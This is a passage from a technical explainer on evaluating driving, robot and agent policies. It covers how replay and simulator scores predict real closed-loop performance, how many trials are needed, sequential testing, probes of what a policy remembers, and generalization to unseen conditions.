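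Short closed-loop tests can also mislead. For a policy that never recovers from mistakes, the expected number of steps off course is at first about εT²/2, where ε is the mistake rate and T is the number of steps, so doubling the length of a drive quadruples that number. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore consider a teacher's corrections most valuable when they cover situations that the student's own actions led to, as in DAgger.

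Replay loses nothing when the policy's actions don't affect its observations. In the two-door listening problem, listening does not move the tiger, so a tester could record a long series of sounds for each of many tigers and score any listening policy on the recordings. A tester could do the same with the hidden shocks in the stock-ordering task. Driving doesn't meet this condition because steering moves the camera, which changes what the policy sees.

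### How well replay predicts closed-loop driving

The traditional replay measure for driving is displacement error, the average distance between the path the policy plans and the path the human took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with closed-loop driving scores for seven systems. A perfect predictor would give a rank correlation of −1. The result was −0.36, which could easily be chance with only seven systems. UniAD had the lowest error but the second-lowest driving score. Earlier researchers had matched the best displacement errors on a popular dataset with a small network that received only the car's own motion and no images.

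NAVSIM is a newer replay benchmark. It asks the policy for a four-second plan, moves the car along it while the other traffic follows its recorded paths, and combines five sub-scores between 0 and 1:

NAVSIM score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) ÷ 12

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in a driving simulator, where the other traffic reacts to the car. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 systems, eight of which had complete scores on both benchmarks.

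| System | NAVSIM score | Collision avoidance | Progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
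| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.90, and they order three of the 28 pairs of systems differently. With only eight systems, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. NAVSIM looks like a much better guide than displacement error, but it is less useful for choosing between good systems. Among the four with the highest NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation is only 0.6. Of the sub-scores, progress predicts the driving score best (0.83). Collision avoidance predicts it worst (0.45), partly because nearly every system avoids nearly every collision in NAVSIM.

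SafeDrive, which has the best collision record, drops from third place to fifth and accounts for two of the three reversed pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, since Bench2Drive penalises slow driving and NAVSIM has no equivalent penalty. Their own data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive makes more progress than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two systems that overtake it, and they used a version of the driving score that reports slow driving separately. Chance may partly explain the reversals, which involve gaps of 6 to 9 points. The same system's driving score varies by about 5 points between runs, and most published scores come from a single run.

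There are still good reasons to expect some reversals. A plan that cuts in sharply can pass in NAVSIM because the car behind keeps to its recorded path, whereas a simulated driver might brake or swerve. Small habits can also have larger effects over a full route. Wang and colleagues give the example of a policy that drives slightly too slowly. It loses about 2% of its progress score over four seconds, but on a longer drive it misses a green light, waits through the red and may run out of time.

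Replay is more reliable for comparing versions of one system than for comparing different systems. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which replay error and closed-loop failures fell together along a regular curve as the developers scaled up one family of models, though the relation did not hold between families. A team can therefore use replay to screen each new version and save closed-loop tests for the versions that pass.

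### Faults in the closed-loop test itself

A closed-loop test can also give misleading results. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrode the driving policies being tested. Many of these policies output a planned path, which a controller turns into steering. Bench2Drive's default controller also receives a target point on the correct route, and it steers towards that point instead of following the planned path whenever doing so needs a smaller steering angle or the car is far from the planned path. In some scenarios it overrode the policy in more than half of all frames, which hid the accumulating errors that a closed-loop test should reveal.

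The researchers removed the override and reran two widely cited systems on ten routes. They also tested a car that drives towards the target point at a constant 5 metres per second without using its sensors.

| Driving score | Default test | Override removed | Override removed, target point corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | n/a | n/a |
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
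| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |

The constant-speed car ignores its observations, like the fixed ordering rule in the stock-ordering task. It scored within five points of both systems, a sign that the default test on these routes barely measured how the systems used their cameras. Removing the override lowered UniAD's score by 34 points and left VAD's unchanged, so scores from the default test aren't comparable even between these two systems.

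The last column shows the scores after correcting a difference between the training data and the test, which a table of observations would have exposed. In the training data, the target point was typically about 5 metres ahead of the car. In the test, the median distance was 65 metres for UniAD and 17 metres for VAD, and the point moved in large jumps. Both scores rose when the test supplied target points like those in training. Ten routes are too few to be sure of gains of 6 or 7 points, but UniAD's drop in score is much larger than the usual variation between runs.

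Bench2Drive's comfort score had a different fault. It gave marks for each second without harsh movement, so a stuck car kept gaining marks. Across eight systems, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary, and the two systems that drove worst got the highest comfort scores. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the calculation and scored comfort per stretch of road, the correlation fell to 0.06.

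UniAD scored 37.6 across all 220 routes after both steering corrections, compared with the published 45.8. It was already last among the eight systems that Wang and colleagues compared, so this change alone would not affect their rank correlation.

### How a simulator replaces the robot's surroundings

For a robot arm, the simulator has to produce the camera images that the policy would receive after each action. It computes where the arm and the objects end up, then renders new images for the policy to use in choosing its next action.

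*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds such a simulator from a short video of a real room. Software reconstructs the scene as many small coloured discs, which together look realistic from any angle, and extracts solid surfaces from them for a physics engine. A generative model turns photographs of the objects into three-dimensional copies. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and about an hour in total.

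The reconstruction alone did not rank policies reliably. The researchers then ran a policy with half of the loop real and half simulated. Simulated physics with real images did not reduce performance, but simulated images with real physics reduced it by about 25% across three tasks. They therefore train each policy briefly on about 350 demonstrations from 15 other simulated scenes to get it used to how the simulator looks. The policy tested then differs slightly from the one deployed, unless the retrained version is deployed.

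Jain and colleagues then compared simulated and real results in six scenes, with 50 simulated and 20 real trials per policy in each. The average correlation was 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. The simulated results had a correlation of 0.98 with those from RoboArena, a benchmark for which many laboratories run the same policies on real arms in their own rooms. These correlations were calculated from no more than five policies. With five, a correlation of 0.9 in a single scene has a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.99. The scenes contained only rigid objects, since cloth and complicated contact are still hard to simulate.

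A learned world model replaces the physics engine with a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the robot's action. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained one on recordings of real robot arms and started it from the first images of RoboArena episodes. After those, the policy saw only generated images. A vision-language model graded each 30-second episode from 0 to 5.

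Over eight policies and 4,186 generated episodes, the average grades correlated with the RoboArena scores at 0.989, with a rank correlation of 0.970. The result depends somewhat on the grading. With a different language model as judge, the correlation was 0.944, and when the two judges counted only complete successes, the correlations were 0.901 and 0.876. Partial credit helps because the world model makes mistakes. For example, an object may vanish just as the gripper closes on it, which would count as the policy's failure in a simple success rate.

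When the policy sees only part of the scene, a world model can lose track of hidden objects, because their positions exist only in the earlier images that the network still takes into account. A physics engine keeps a cup where it was even when the arm hides it. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) designed a memory that keeps the first image, a thinned-out history and the most recent images. They also trained their model on its own generated images, because a world model's small errors accumulate just as a policy's do. Even so, a physics engine is the safer choice for testing whether a policy remembers what it can no longer see.

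Success rates in PrimeSim had a correlation of 0.99 with those in LIBERO, which is itself a simulator. This is good evidence that PrimeSim can reproduce LIBERO, but weak evidence about real robots. When Jain and colleagues tested LIBERO as a predictor, nearly all their policies scored between 90% and 95% in it, although in reality they ranged from poor to good. If LIBERO had a correlation of 0.3 with reality, PrimeSim's correlation with reality over the same policies would be between 0.16 and 0.43. PrimeSim also still has difficulty with the hardest part of manipulation, which is how objects respond to being pushed, turned or dropped. It scored 37.1 for this on a separate benchmark, its lowest mark on the benchmark's five parts, although the best of the other five models scored only 25.0.

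### Why reported correlations range from 0.05 to 0.99

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, also compared a world model's scores with real RoboArena results and found almost no relation.

| Study | Predictor | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Physics simulator built from video | Real trials in the same six scenes | 0.9 on average |
| Jain and colleagues | The same simulator | RoboArena scores | 0.98 |
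| Jeon and colleagues | World model | RoboArena scores, eight policies | 0.989 |
| Davies and colleagues | World model | Another simulator | 0.99 |
| Badithela and colleagues | World model | RoboArena scores, six policies | 0.05 |
| Badithela and colleagues | World model tuned on similar scenes | Real towel folding | 0.89 |

The choice of policies explains much of the difference. The correlation of 0.05 was calculated over six policies whose average real scores ranged from 0.350 to 0.459. It left out a seventh policy, which scored 0.051. If the world model's scores for the six had been as spread out as the real ones, still with a correlation of 0.05, and its score for the seventh had been as far below them as the real score was, the correlation over all seven would be 0.95. The seventh policy alone accounts for 94% of the variation in the real scores, so a predictor can achieve a high correlation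 by giving one very bad policy a low score, even if it cannot rank the other six.

Jain and colleagues compared only a few policies, including a version of this seventh one, so their correlations may depend heavily on it. The ranking in RoboWorld is harder to dismiss. If one of eight policies came last on both lists and the others were in random order, the rank correlation would average 0.33. The reported correlation is 0.970, about what would result if the two lists differed only by a swap of two neighbouring policies.

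The correlation of 0.05 is also weak evidence against the world model, because with six policies its 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.8. The policies were so similar that Badithela and colleagues could not rank the best five even with 5,106 real trials. The two studies also used different world models, and the towel-folding result suggests that a world model predicts much better after training on recordings from a similar setting.

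The reported correlations are therefore compatible. A good simulator or world model can separate policies that differ greatly, but nobody has yet shown that one can reliably rank close competitors across many rooms and tasks. Developers can rely on simulation much more for discarding weak candidates than for choosing between the last two.

Correlation also ignores how high the scores are. If three policies succeed in 20%, 30% and 40% of simulated trials and in 60%, 75% and 90% of real ones, the correlation is exactly 1, but the simulated rates are far too low. A decision to deploy usually depends on whether the success rate is high enough, so the estimate of that rate has to come from real trials or from a simulator whose success rates have been checked against real trials.

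### What twenty or three hundred trials can show

Robotics researchers commonly run 20 to 30 real trials per policy. If a policy succeeds in 16 of 20, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 0.58 to 0.92. Another policy that succeeds in 12 of 20 might be just as good. A tester needs about 290 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 0.8 and 0.7.

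Simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed if the tester runs each real trial's starting conditions in the simulator too. The estimate is the simulator's average over many runs, plus the average difference (real minus simulated) in the paired trials. If 16 of 20 real trials succeed, the estimated success rate has a standard error of 0.089. If the simulator gives the same outcome in 19 of the 20 and the tester adds 1,000 simulated runs, the standard error falls to about 0.05, which would otherwise take about 60 real trials. If the simulator agrees in only 17, the standard error hardly falls. The correlations in the table above compare averages over whole policies, so they don't show how often a simulator agrees with reality on individual trials.

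Detecting rare failures takes even more trials. If a policy completes 300 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, because a policy that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of doing so (0.99³⁰⁰). But suppose the policy falls on every wet floor and never fails otherwise. Its chance of completing 300 trials without a failure is the same 5% if 1% of episodes include a wet floor, and 22% if only 0.5% do.

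Stratified testing deals with this by setting aside trials for conditions that matter. The overall failure rate is

F = Σₖ wₖ fₖ

where wₖ is the share of episodes in use with condition k and fₖ is the failure rate under that condition. The tester could run 270 trials on dry floors and 30 on wet ones. If none fails, the failure rate is below 1.4% on dry floors and below 12% on wet ones, with 95% confidence in both statements together. The bound on the overall rate rises from 1.0% to about 1.5%, but the tester has ruled out a policy that always falls on wet floors. If a customer's floors turn out to be wet in 10% of episodes, the tester can recalculate F with new weights and needs no new trials.

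The condition can be a hidden variable, because the tester can wet the floor even if the policy can't sense it. In a simulator, the tester can also script rare histories. The faulty policy in the two-door problem went wrong only after fifteen or more listens, so a tester who plays twelve alternating sounds and then three from the left will see the fault in the first episode. Stratified testing covers only the conditions someone thought of, so it is sensible to keep some trials that sample ordinary use at random.

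### Stopping early without fooling yourself

Real trials are expensive, so it helps to stop them once the answer seems clear. Sequential tests allow this because they account for repeated checks of the results. With an ordinary statistical test, checking five times at equal intervals raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

One such test works like a series of bets. To find out whether a policy's failure rate is below 10%, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.98/0.90 after each success and by 0.02/0.10 after each failure, where 2% is the failure rate the tester hopes for. If the true failure rate is 10% or more, the stake has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check after every trial and accept the policy as soon as the stake reaches 20.

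A policy that never fails passes after 36 trials, and one with a single early failure passes after 56. A conventional test that permits no failures needs only 29 trials, but it ends at the first failure, and a tester who continues past that point loses the 5% guarantee.

AnyRank applies the same principle to ranking several policies. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so dividing a permitted error of 10% equally leaves less than half a percent for each pair, which makes every comparison slow. When AnyRank settles one pair, it reassigns that pair's share of the permitted error to the undecided pairs. It also directs new trials to where they are likely to help most. With four RoboArena policies, AnyRank used about half as many real trials as equal division.

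The method can use simulated scores to decide how to divide the permitted error at the start. A poor simulator may then require extra real trials, but the chance of a wrong ranking stays within the stated 10%. In the towel-folding task, where the world model had a correlation of 0.89 with reality, using it reduced the number of real trials needed for the full ranking only from 204 to 195.

These guarantees assume that the trials are independent draws from the same conditions the policy will face in use. That assumption fails if someone bumps the camera halfway through the trials, or if the laboratory is tidier than the customer's kitchen. Running more trials in the laboratory will not correct the second problem.

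*Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes training policies so that a short test is a good guide to their later behaviour. The policy learns to seek a high reward while keeping its evaluation error low. This error is the difference between the reward it earns and a prediction based on a few episodes in an assessment environment, which may differ from the place of use. Keeping the error low can reduce the reward, because the best way to act may be hard to predict, so the method trains the predictor together with the policy to lessen this conflict. The prediction can still fail under conditions that training never included, since training does not penalise errors there.

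## Test what the policy remembers

A robot that presses a button after picking up a cube three times may have counted the pickups, or it may have learned roughly how long three pickups take. Its score would be the same either way unless someone paused it partway through. Closed-loop tests show whether a policy succeeds, but the evaluator has to test its memory directly to find out whether it succeeds by remembering. The evaluator should first check that the task needs memory, because otherwise a high score isn't evidence that the policy has memory.

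### Does the task need memory?

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces POBAX, a benchmark of tasks in which agents that receive more of the state score higher, all else equal. The paper calls such tasks memory-improvable. One is Battleship, where a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. An agent that observes only whether its last shot hit provides the baseline score, and one that receives a grid of all its past hits and misses provides the upper limit, since the grid holds everything a perfect memory would. Showing the agent the ships as well would raise the score beyond what any memory could achieve.

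If the floor and the ceiling are equal, a good score is not evidence that the policy uses memory. This is a risk with popular tests that only add noise to the observations. In noisy pole-balancing, for example, agents that use only the current observation do well.

Holding everything else equal is hard. On several simulated robots, recurrent networks that received only part of the state outscored memoryless networks that received all of it. Comparing only those two would lead an evaluator to credit memory with a gain that came from the type of network. Wider networks and more parallel copies of the environment also changed the scores. Tao and colleagues therefore fix these settings for each task and vary only the inputs. They found that three algorithms with memory all scored between the floor and the ceiling, averaged over 30 training runs.

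Adding a memory can also lower the score. *POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) pairs each partially observable game with a fully observable twin that has the same rules, actions and image format. In the twins, where memory is unnecessary, two of three recurrent networks did noticeably worse than a network without memory. A recurrent policy may therefore score poorly for reasons other than forgetting. The third recurrent network scored 0.95 on the hardest pole-balancing game and 0.97 on its twin, but 0.40 on the hardest navigation game and 0.94 on its twin. Its memory is worth investigating in navigation, although part of that gap may be due to missing information that no memory could recover.

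An evaluator without access to the hidden state can use a method from *Gated Memory Policy* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) to estimate when a policy needs memory. The evaluator trains one robot policy with memory and one without, then compares how well each predicts a demonstrator's actions at every step of held-out recordings. Memory matters at the steps where it clearly reduces the error. The method can overstate the need for memory, because the policy with memory can also reduce its error by repeating the demonstrator's last action.

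### Two value estimates that should agree

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, detect missing information by comparing two estimates of each observation's value. The Monte Carlo estimate (λ = 1) averages the total reward that followed the observation. The one-step estimate (λ = 0) adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation, which is correct only if that next observation contains everything relevant about the past. These are the two extremes of λ, the setting that determined the size of the critic's error in Gözel's control problem.

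The T-maze, a standard memory test, is a small example. A coloured square at the start shows whether the prize is up or down at the far end of a corridor. After that, every episode looks the same until the agent turns. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and a policy without memory goes up two-thirds of the time.

| Observation | Monte Carlo estimate | One-step estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Blue start (prize is up) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
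| Red start (prize is down) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Corridor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Junction | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The one-step estimate for each start comes from the corridor, which looks the same for both colours, so both starts get the same estimate. The lambda-discrepancy is the overall size of the disagreement between the two methods, for instance the root mean square over the observations and actions that occur. If the observation at every step included the starting colour, both methods would give 2/3 and 1/3, and the discrepancy would be zero.

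If the policy turns upward with probability q, the estimates at the start differ by |q − 1/2|, so they fail to reveal the missing information only when q = 1/2. Allen and colleagues prove more generally that if any memoryless policy in a given environment produces a discrepancy, almost all of them do. In a few environments, none does. In one of their examples, the agent sees two colours in succession, and the correct turn depends on whether they match. Neither colour alone predicts the reward, so both estimates are zero everywhere. Adding a single bit of randomly chosen memory nearly always reveals the problem.

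An evaluator can calculate both estimates from the policy's memory state instead of the raw observation. Estimates differ before they have converged, so only a lasting difference means that the memory has lost information that predicts reward. Even then, the lost information may be useless for choosing actions. If the colour in the T-maze gave the size of the prize and the prize was always up, the estimates would still differ, but remembering the colour would not help.

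### Copied actions and accidental patterns

People move robot arms smoothly, so in most demonstrations the next action resembles the last one. A policy that receives several past frames can infer the last action from them and repeat it. Copying the last action predicts the demonstrations well but makes the policy slow to react to what is in front of it. Researchers call this the copycat problem.

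Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, argue that copying is one case of a wider problem. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations cover very few of them, and a policy can learn to rely on any pattern that happens to hold in those few. They tested this with a real two-armed robot on four tasks, such as searching drawers for a key.

| What the policy receives | Average success |
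|---|---|
| Current observation only | 14.4% |
| Evenly spaced past frames | 12.8% |
| The same frames, with extra training to predict past actions | 31.8% |
| A few keyframes (BPP) | 53.6% |

All four tasks require memory, but adding plain history slightly lowered the average. In one task, the robot had to drop two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl. The policy with plain history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if it were replaying a demonstration.

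Inspecting such a policy's memory can mislead an evaluator. In one simulated task, a robot had to press seven buttons in a fixed order, so it needed to keep track of how many it had pressed. Mark and colleagues added a training objective that rewarded the network for predicting this number. Its predictions improved on new recordings of the expert, but on the policy's own episodes their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. An evaluator who used expert recordings to look for the number in the network's internal representation would have preferred the worse policy. Such a check has to use episodes in which the tested policy acted.

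BPP uses a vision-language model to pick out keyframes, the frames in which something relevant happened, such as a successful scoop. Many different histories then reduce to the same few images, so the demonstrations cover them better. On a task with mugs, the policy with plain history caught up with BPP once it had enough demonstrations, which supports the explanation that poor coverage was the problem. Relying on keyframes also adds a risk of errors. The vision-language model sometimes mistook an empty-handed drop for a successful one, and the robot then finished too early.

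### Memory that works as a clock

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) studies a published robot policy on two simulated counting tasks. In one, the robot picks up and puts down a cube a requested number of times, then presses a button. In the other, it swings a cube back and forth between two targets. The policy's memory holds 32 timestamped frames, spaced evenly over the episode so far.

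Adding two five-second pauses to each episode, without changing anything in the scene, cut success from 47 to 16 of 50 episodes in the pickup task and from 44 to 10 in the swinging task. In nearly all the failures, the robot pressed the button too early. In the pickup task, it still succeeded in all 16 episodes that required one pickup, but in none of the 34 that required more. Making the robot roll its wrist instead of holding still reduced success in the pickup task by as much.

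To check whether the pauses themselves had disturbed the robot, Zhang and An repeated them but kept those frames out of its memory and stopped the time stamps. Success returned to 45 and 47 of 50, which shows that the fault was in the memory. In another experiment, they left out the pauses and multiplied the time stamps in memory by 1.5. Success in the pickup task fell from 47 to 18, and in every failure the robot pressed too early. When they halved the time stamps, the robot made extra pickups.

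The policy had learned to use elapsed time because the demonstrations proceeded at a steady pace with almost no idle stretches. Elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy in the pickup task and 80% in the swinging task. Any test with the same steady pace would miss the fault.

When a policy was trained without time stamps, a pause still reduced its successes from 42 to 21 in the pickup task and from 47 to 14 in the swinging task, because the frames from the pause still took up places in its memory. Those frames can also push out ones the policy needs. In a task that begins with a demonstration video, two 15-second pauses reduced successes from 33 to 7 of 50, and keeping the pauses out of memory raised the number back to 36.

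Policies with other kinds of memory reacted differently to the wrist movements. The table gives successes out of 50 in the pickup task.

| What the memory keeps | Uninterrupted | With wrist movements |
|---|---|---|
| Frames evenly spaced in time | 47 | 16 |
| Parts of the image that changed | 39 | 21 |
| Keyframes for completed sub-goals | 38 | 38 |
| Text notes of completed sub-goals | 46 | 47 |
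| Nothing | 18 | 20 |

The policy with evenly spaced frames looks as good as the one with text notes on the uninterrupted test, but their results differ by 31 episodes when the test includes a few seconds of wrist movement.

Training with pauses did not solve the problem either, and it made the policy worse at counting. Collapsing each stretch in which the world returned to an earlier state into a single frame recovered at least half of the lost successes without retraining. However, the detector for these stretches relied on simulator information that a real robot would have to estimate, and it sometimes treated a real pickup as an interval in which nothing had happened. The interruptions were all scripted and simulated, so the results do not show how often robots in use would fail this way, although real robots do wait for slow planners and for people who have paused them.

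### Old observations that disturb later actions

In a fully observable game, the latest observation contains everything the policy needs. In *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues measured how strongly a recurrent policy's value estimate at the end of an episode depended on each earlier observation. Almost all of the dependence should have come from the final third, but it was spread over the whole episode, even though the network had a direct connection that bypassed its memory. They write that such value functions "smear credit over irrelevant history".

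Dependence on past observations makes a policy fragile. Wang and colleagues recorded an episode of pole-balancing, added random noise to one observation, and passed the otherwise unchanged recording to the network. Fifty steps later, the network preferred a different action than it did without the noise. After a hundred steps, its preferred action was correct again, but its value estimate was still wrong. They call the experiment a proof of concept, and it covers only one type of network and a simple task. A policy that stores only its last few observations would be safer in this respect, because the noisy one eventually drops out.

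### Facts the policy cannot replace

Most memory tests give the policy one fact and check whether it still remembers that fact at the end. But facts change during deployment. A warehouse robot that remembers perfectly where a box was yesterday will drive to the wrong shelf if someone has since moved it.

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests this by joining several T-mazes. Each corridor begins with a new cue that replaces the previous one, and an episode succeeds only if every turn is correct. The table shows success rates for corridors of up to ten steps. The researchers trained each policy on the same kind of maze they tested it on.

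| Memory | One corridor, random length | Three corridors, fixed length | Three corridors, random lengths | Ten corridors, random lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (learns when to forget) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| FFM (traces that fade over time) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SHM (learns what to strengthen or weaken) | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| GTrXL (a transformer with stored past states) | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
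| None | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

FFM scores perfectly at remembering one cue and at replacing cues in corridors of fixed length, but it fails completely when the lengths vary. With a fixed length, the latest cue is always the same number of steps back, so FFM can probably identify it by how much its memory trace has faded. An evaluator who tested replacement at only one corridor length would have passed this policy.

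Holding on to old cues cannot fully explain the zeros. If the cues are independent, a policy that followed the first one at every junction would get through three corridors a quarter of the time. The failed policies had probably also lost track of something more basic, such as when to turn.

The LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, succeeded partly because its gates control what it keeps in memory. A recurrent network without gates succeeded in only a few of the same settings. But every policy, including the LSTM, scored zero in a harder task with three coloured cubes that sometimes jumped to new positions. Passing a test with one changing fact is therefore weak evidence that a policy can keep track of several.

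### Five changes to the history

These experiments suggest a few tests in which the evaluator changes the history and compares the policy's later decisions with those it makes after the original history.

| Change | Result with a good memory | Results that reveal a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alter one past observation and keep the present fixed | The decision changes only if the altered detail matters | An irrelevant detail changes the decision (contamination or an accidental pattern); the action continues an earlier motion (copying); a relevant detail has no effect (nothing stored) |
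| Vary the delay between a cue and its use | The policy follows the cue at the right event | It acts after the usual time instead of at the event (clock); it guesses after long delays (the cue has dropped out) |
| Swap the order of two past events | The decision changes only if the order matters | It obeys the older of two conflicting cues (failed replacement); it changes its choice although the order is irrelevant (accidental pattern) |
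| Insert an irrelevant episode | Nothing changes | It stops early (clock); it loses an earlier cue (pushed out of memory); it acts strangely much later (contamination) |
| Change a remembered fact | It acts on the new fact | It acts on the old fact (failed replacement); it guesses (both facts lost) |

In the two-door listening problem, for example, swapping the first two sounds in "left, right, left" should not change the lead-of-three policy's next action, because the lead stays the same.

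A memory test has to include the decision that depends on the remembered fact. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, and then waits. Its action while waiting depends on neither fact, but it must remember both. If each fact has two equally likely options, the robot needs two bits of memory until the grasp, one until the placement and none afterwards. If the evaluator changes the slot and checks only the next action, the policy will appear to have stored nothing, so the test has to continue until the robot places the object.

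The altered history must also be possible. If the robot has already turned towards the left slot, changing the old cue to "right" creates a history that the policy would never have produced. A waiting period avoids this problem because the robot does the same thing during it whatever the cue was.

A policy can also pass without using its memory. Li and colleagues point out that a robot may store a fact in its own posture, for instance by leaning towards the correct slot while it waits. The observation can also reveal the answer. When they deliberately added the correct slot to the observation, success rose from 0.59 to 0.96. An evaluator can check for both problems by training a small classifier to predict the cue from the current observation alone, including the joint angles. If the classifier does better than chance just before the decision, the task is not a clean test of memory.

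When a changed history does cause failures, Zhang and An's control shows whether memory is responsible by repeating the same physical event while keeping it out of memory. Repeating the unchanged test is also useful, since two runs of one condition in their study gave different outcomes in 8 of 50 episodes. Starting both versions from the same conditions makes small samples more informative. With pauses in the pickup task, the policy failed 31 episodes that it had otherwise completed, and completed none that it had otherwise failed. Even six new failures and no new successes would be unlikely to arise by chance, with a probability of about 3% (2 × 0.5⁶).

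### Notes that store guesses as facts

Language-model agents often keep written notes between sessions. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose calls to an online service time out several times. The agent writes down that the service has failed, although the service may only have been limiting the number of requests. In later sessions it reads the note and avoids the service, so it never makes the call that could prove the note wrong.

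The note keeps only the most likely state from the belief and drops its probability. In the two-door problem, the note would read "the tiger is on the left" whether the policy had heard one sound from the left or three, although one sound is not enough to justify opening a door.

Liao and colleagues' system stores several possible conclusions, each with a number between 0 and 1. New supporting evidence of strength Δ raises a conclusion's number p to

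p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

with a maximum of 0.99. If "the service has failed" and "the service is limiting requests" both stand at 0.7, another timeout that supports each with strength 0.7 raises both to 0.91. They now add up to 1.82, so they cannot be probabilities of competing explanations, and Liao and colleagues describe them as confidence scores.

The system lowers a conclusion's number to 0.25 when evidence contradicts it, however strong the earlier support was. After three sounds from the left, one from the right should reduce the belief in "left" only from 0.995 to 0.97, whereas a drop to 0.25 would leave the agent favouring the wrong side. Unlike plain notes, the system keeps alternatives available, but it does not calculate a belief.

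In a text-based household simulation, an agent with this memory completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best competing memory and 22.3% with no memory. When the researchers changed their system to store single conclusions, success fell to 28.7%. The best competitor also stores text without probabilities, so the drop probably reflects how much the rest of this system depends on probabilities, rather than a general weakness of plain notes.

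The most useful experiment for an evaluator comes from Liao and colleagues, who planted false notes and then supplied new evidence, some of it unreliable. Their system corrected the notes nearly twice as often as one that stored single conclusions, and took 4.75 steps on average. An evaluator can run two versions of this test on any agent that keeps notes. In the first, the evaluator plants a note that a working tool is broken and counts how many sessions pass before the agent tries the tool again. In the second, the evaluator plants the same note, shows the agent a successful call to the tool, and checks whether the note changes. An agent that fails only the first version can correct its notes but doesn't look for the evidence it needs, so occasional scheduled retries may be enough.

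## Test conditions the policy was not trained on

Training covers a limited number of situations, and a deployed policy soon encounters others. A robot trained in 200 kitchens, for example, has to work in a customer's kitchen that was not among them. Its cameras may show the whole room without showing what will happen when it pulls an unfamiliar kind of handle. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that this uncertainty makes a new situation partially observable even if the observation contains its full state. Many different sets of rules fit everything that happened in training but predict different outcomes in the new kitchen, and the policy cannot tell which set is true.

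### The epistemic POMDP

To make the argument exact, let D be the evidence from training and let M be a possible world, meaning a complete set of rules that also covers the situations training left out. A prior gives each world a probability before training, and Bayes' rule updates it to P(M | D). In the epistemic POMDP, each episode starts by drawing one world from P(M | D) and stays in it until the end. The policy observes the state within that world but never learns directly which world it is in. ("Epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.) The policy's score in this problem is

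J(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) J_M(π)

where J_M(π) is its score in world M. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this equals the expected test score, provided that the true world was drawn from the prior.

The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so the result depends heavily on that proviso. Because nobody has a correct prior over kitchens, an evaluator cannot calculate a test score this way. The result is more useful as a description of which policies do well in new situations. These policies act sensibly across many possible worlds and use what happens during the episode to work out which one they are in. The designer who treated hearing accuracy as a hidden variable in the two-door problem was solving a small epistemic POMDP.

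A policy that is best in nearly every possible world can still be a poor choice. If an action earns 1 point in 99% of worlds and loses 200 in the rest, it loses 1.01 points on average, and doing nothing would be better. Ghosh and colleagues also give a case with two equally likely worlds and two risky actions. Each action earns 1 point in one world and loses 2 in the other. A policy without memory should take neither, although doing nothing is not the best action in either world. A policy with memory can try one of them, losing half a point on average, and use the result to choose the right action from then on.

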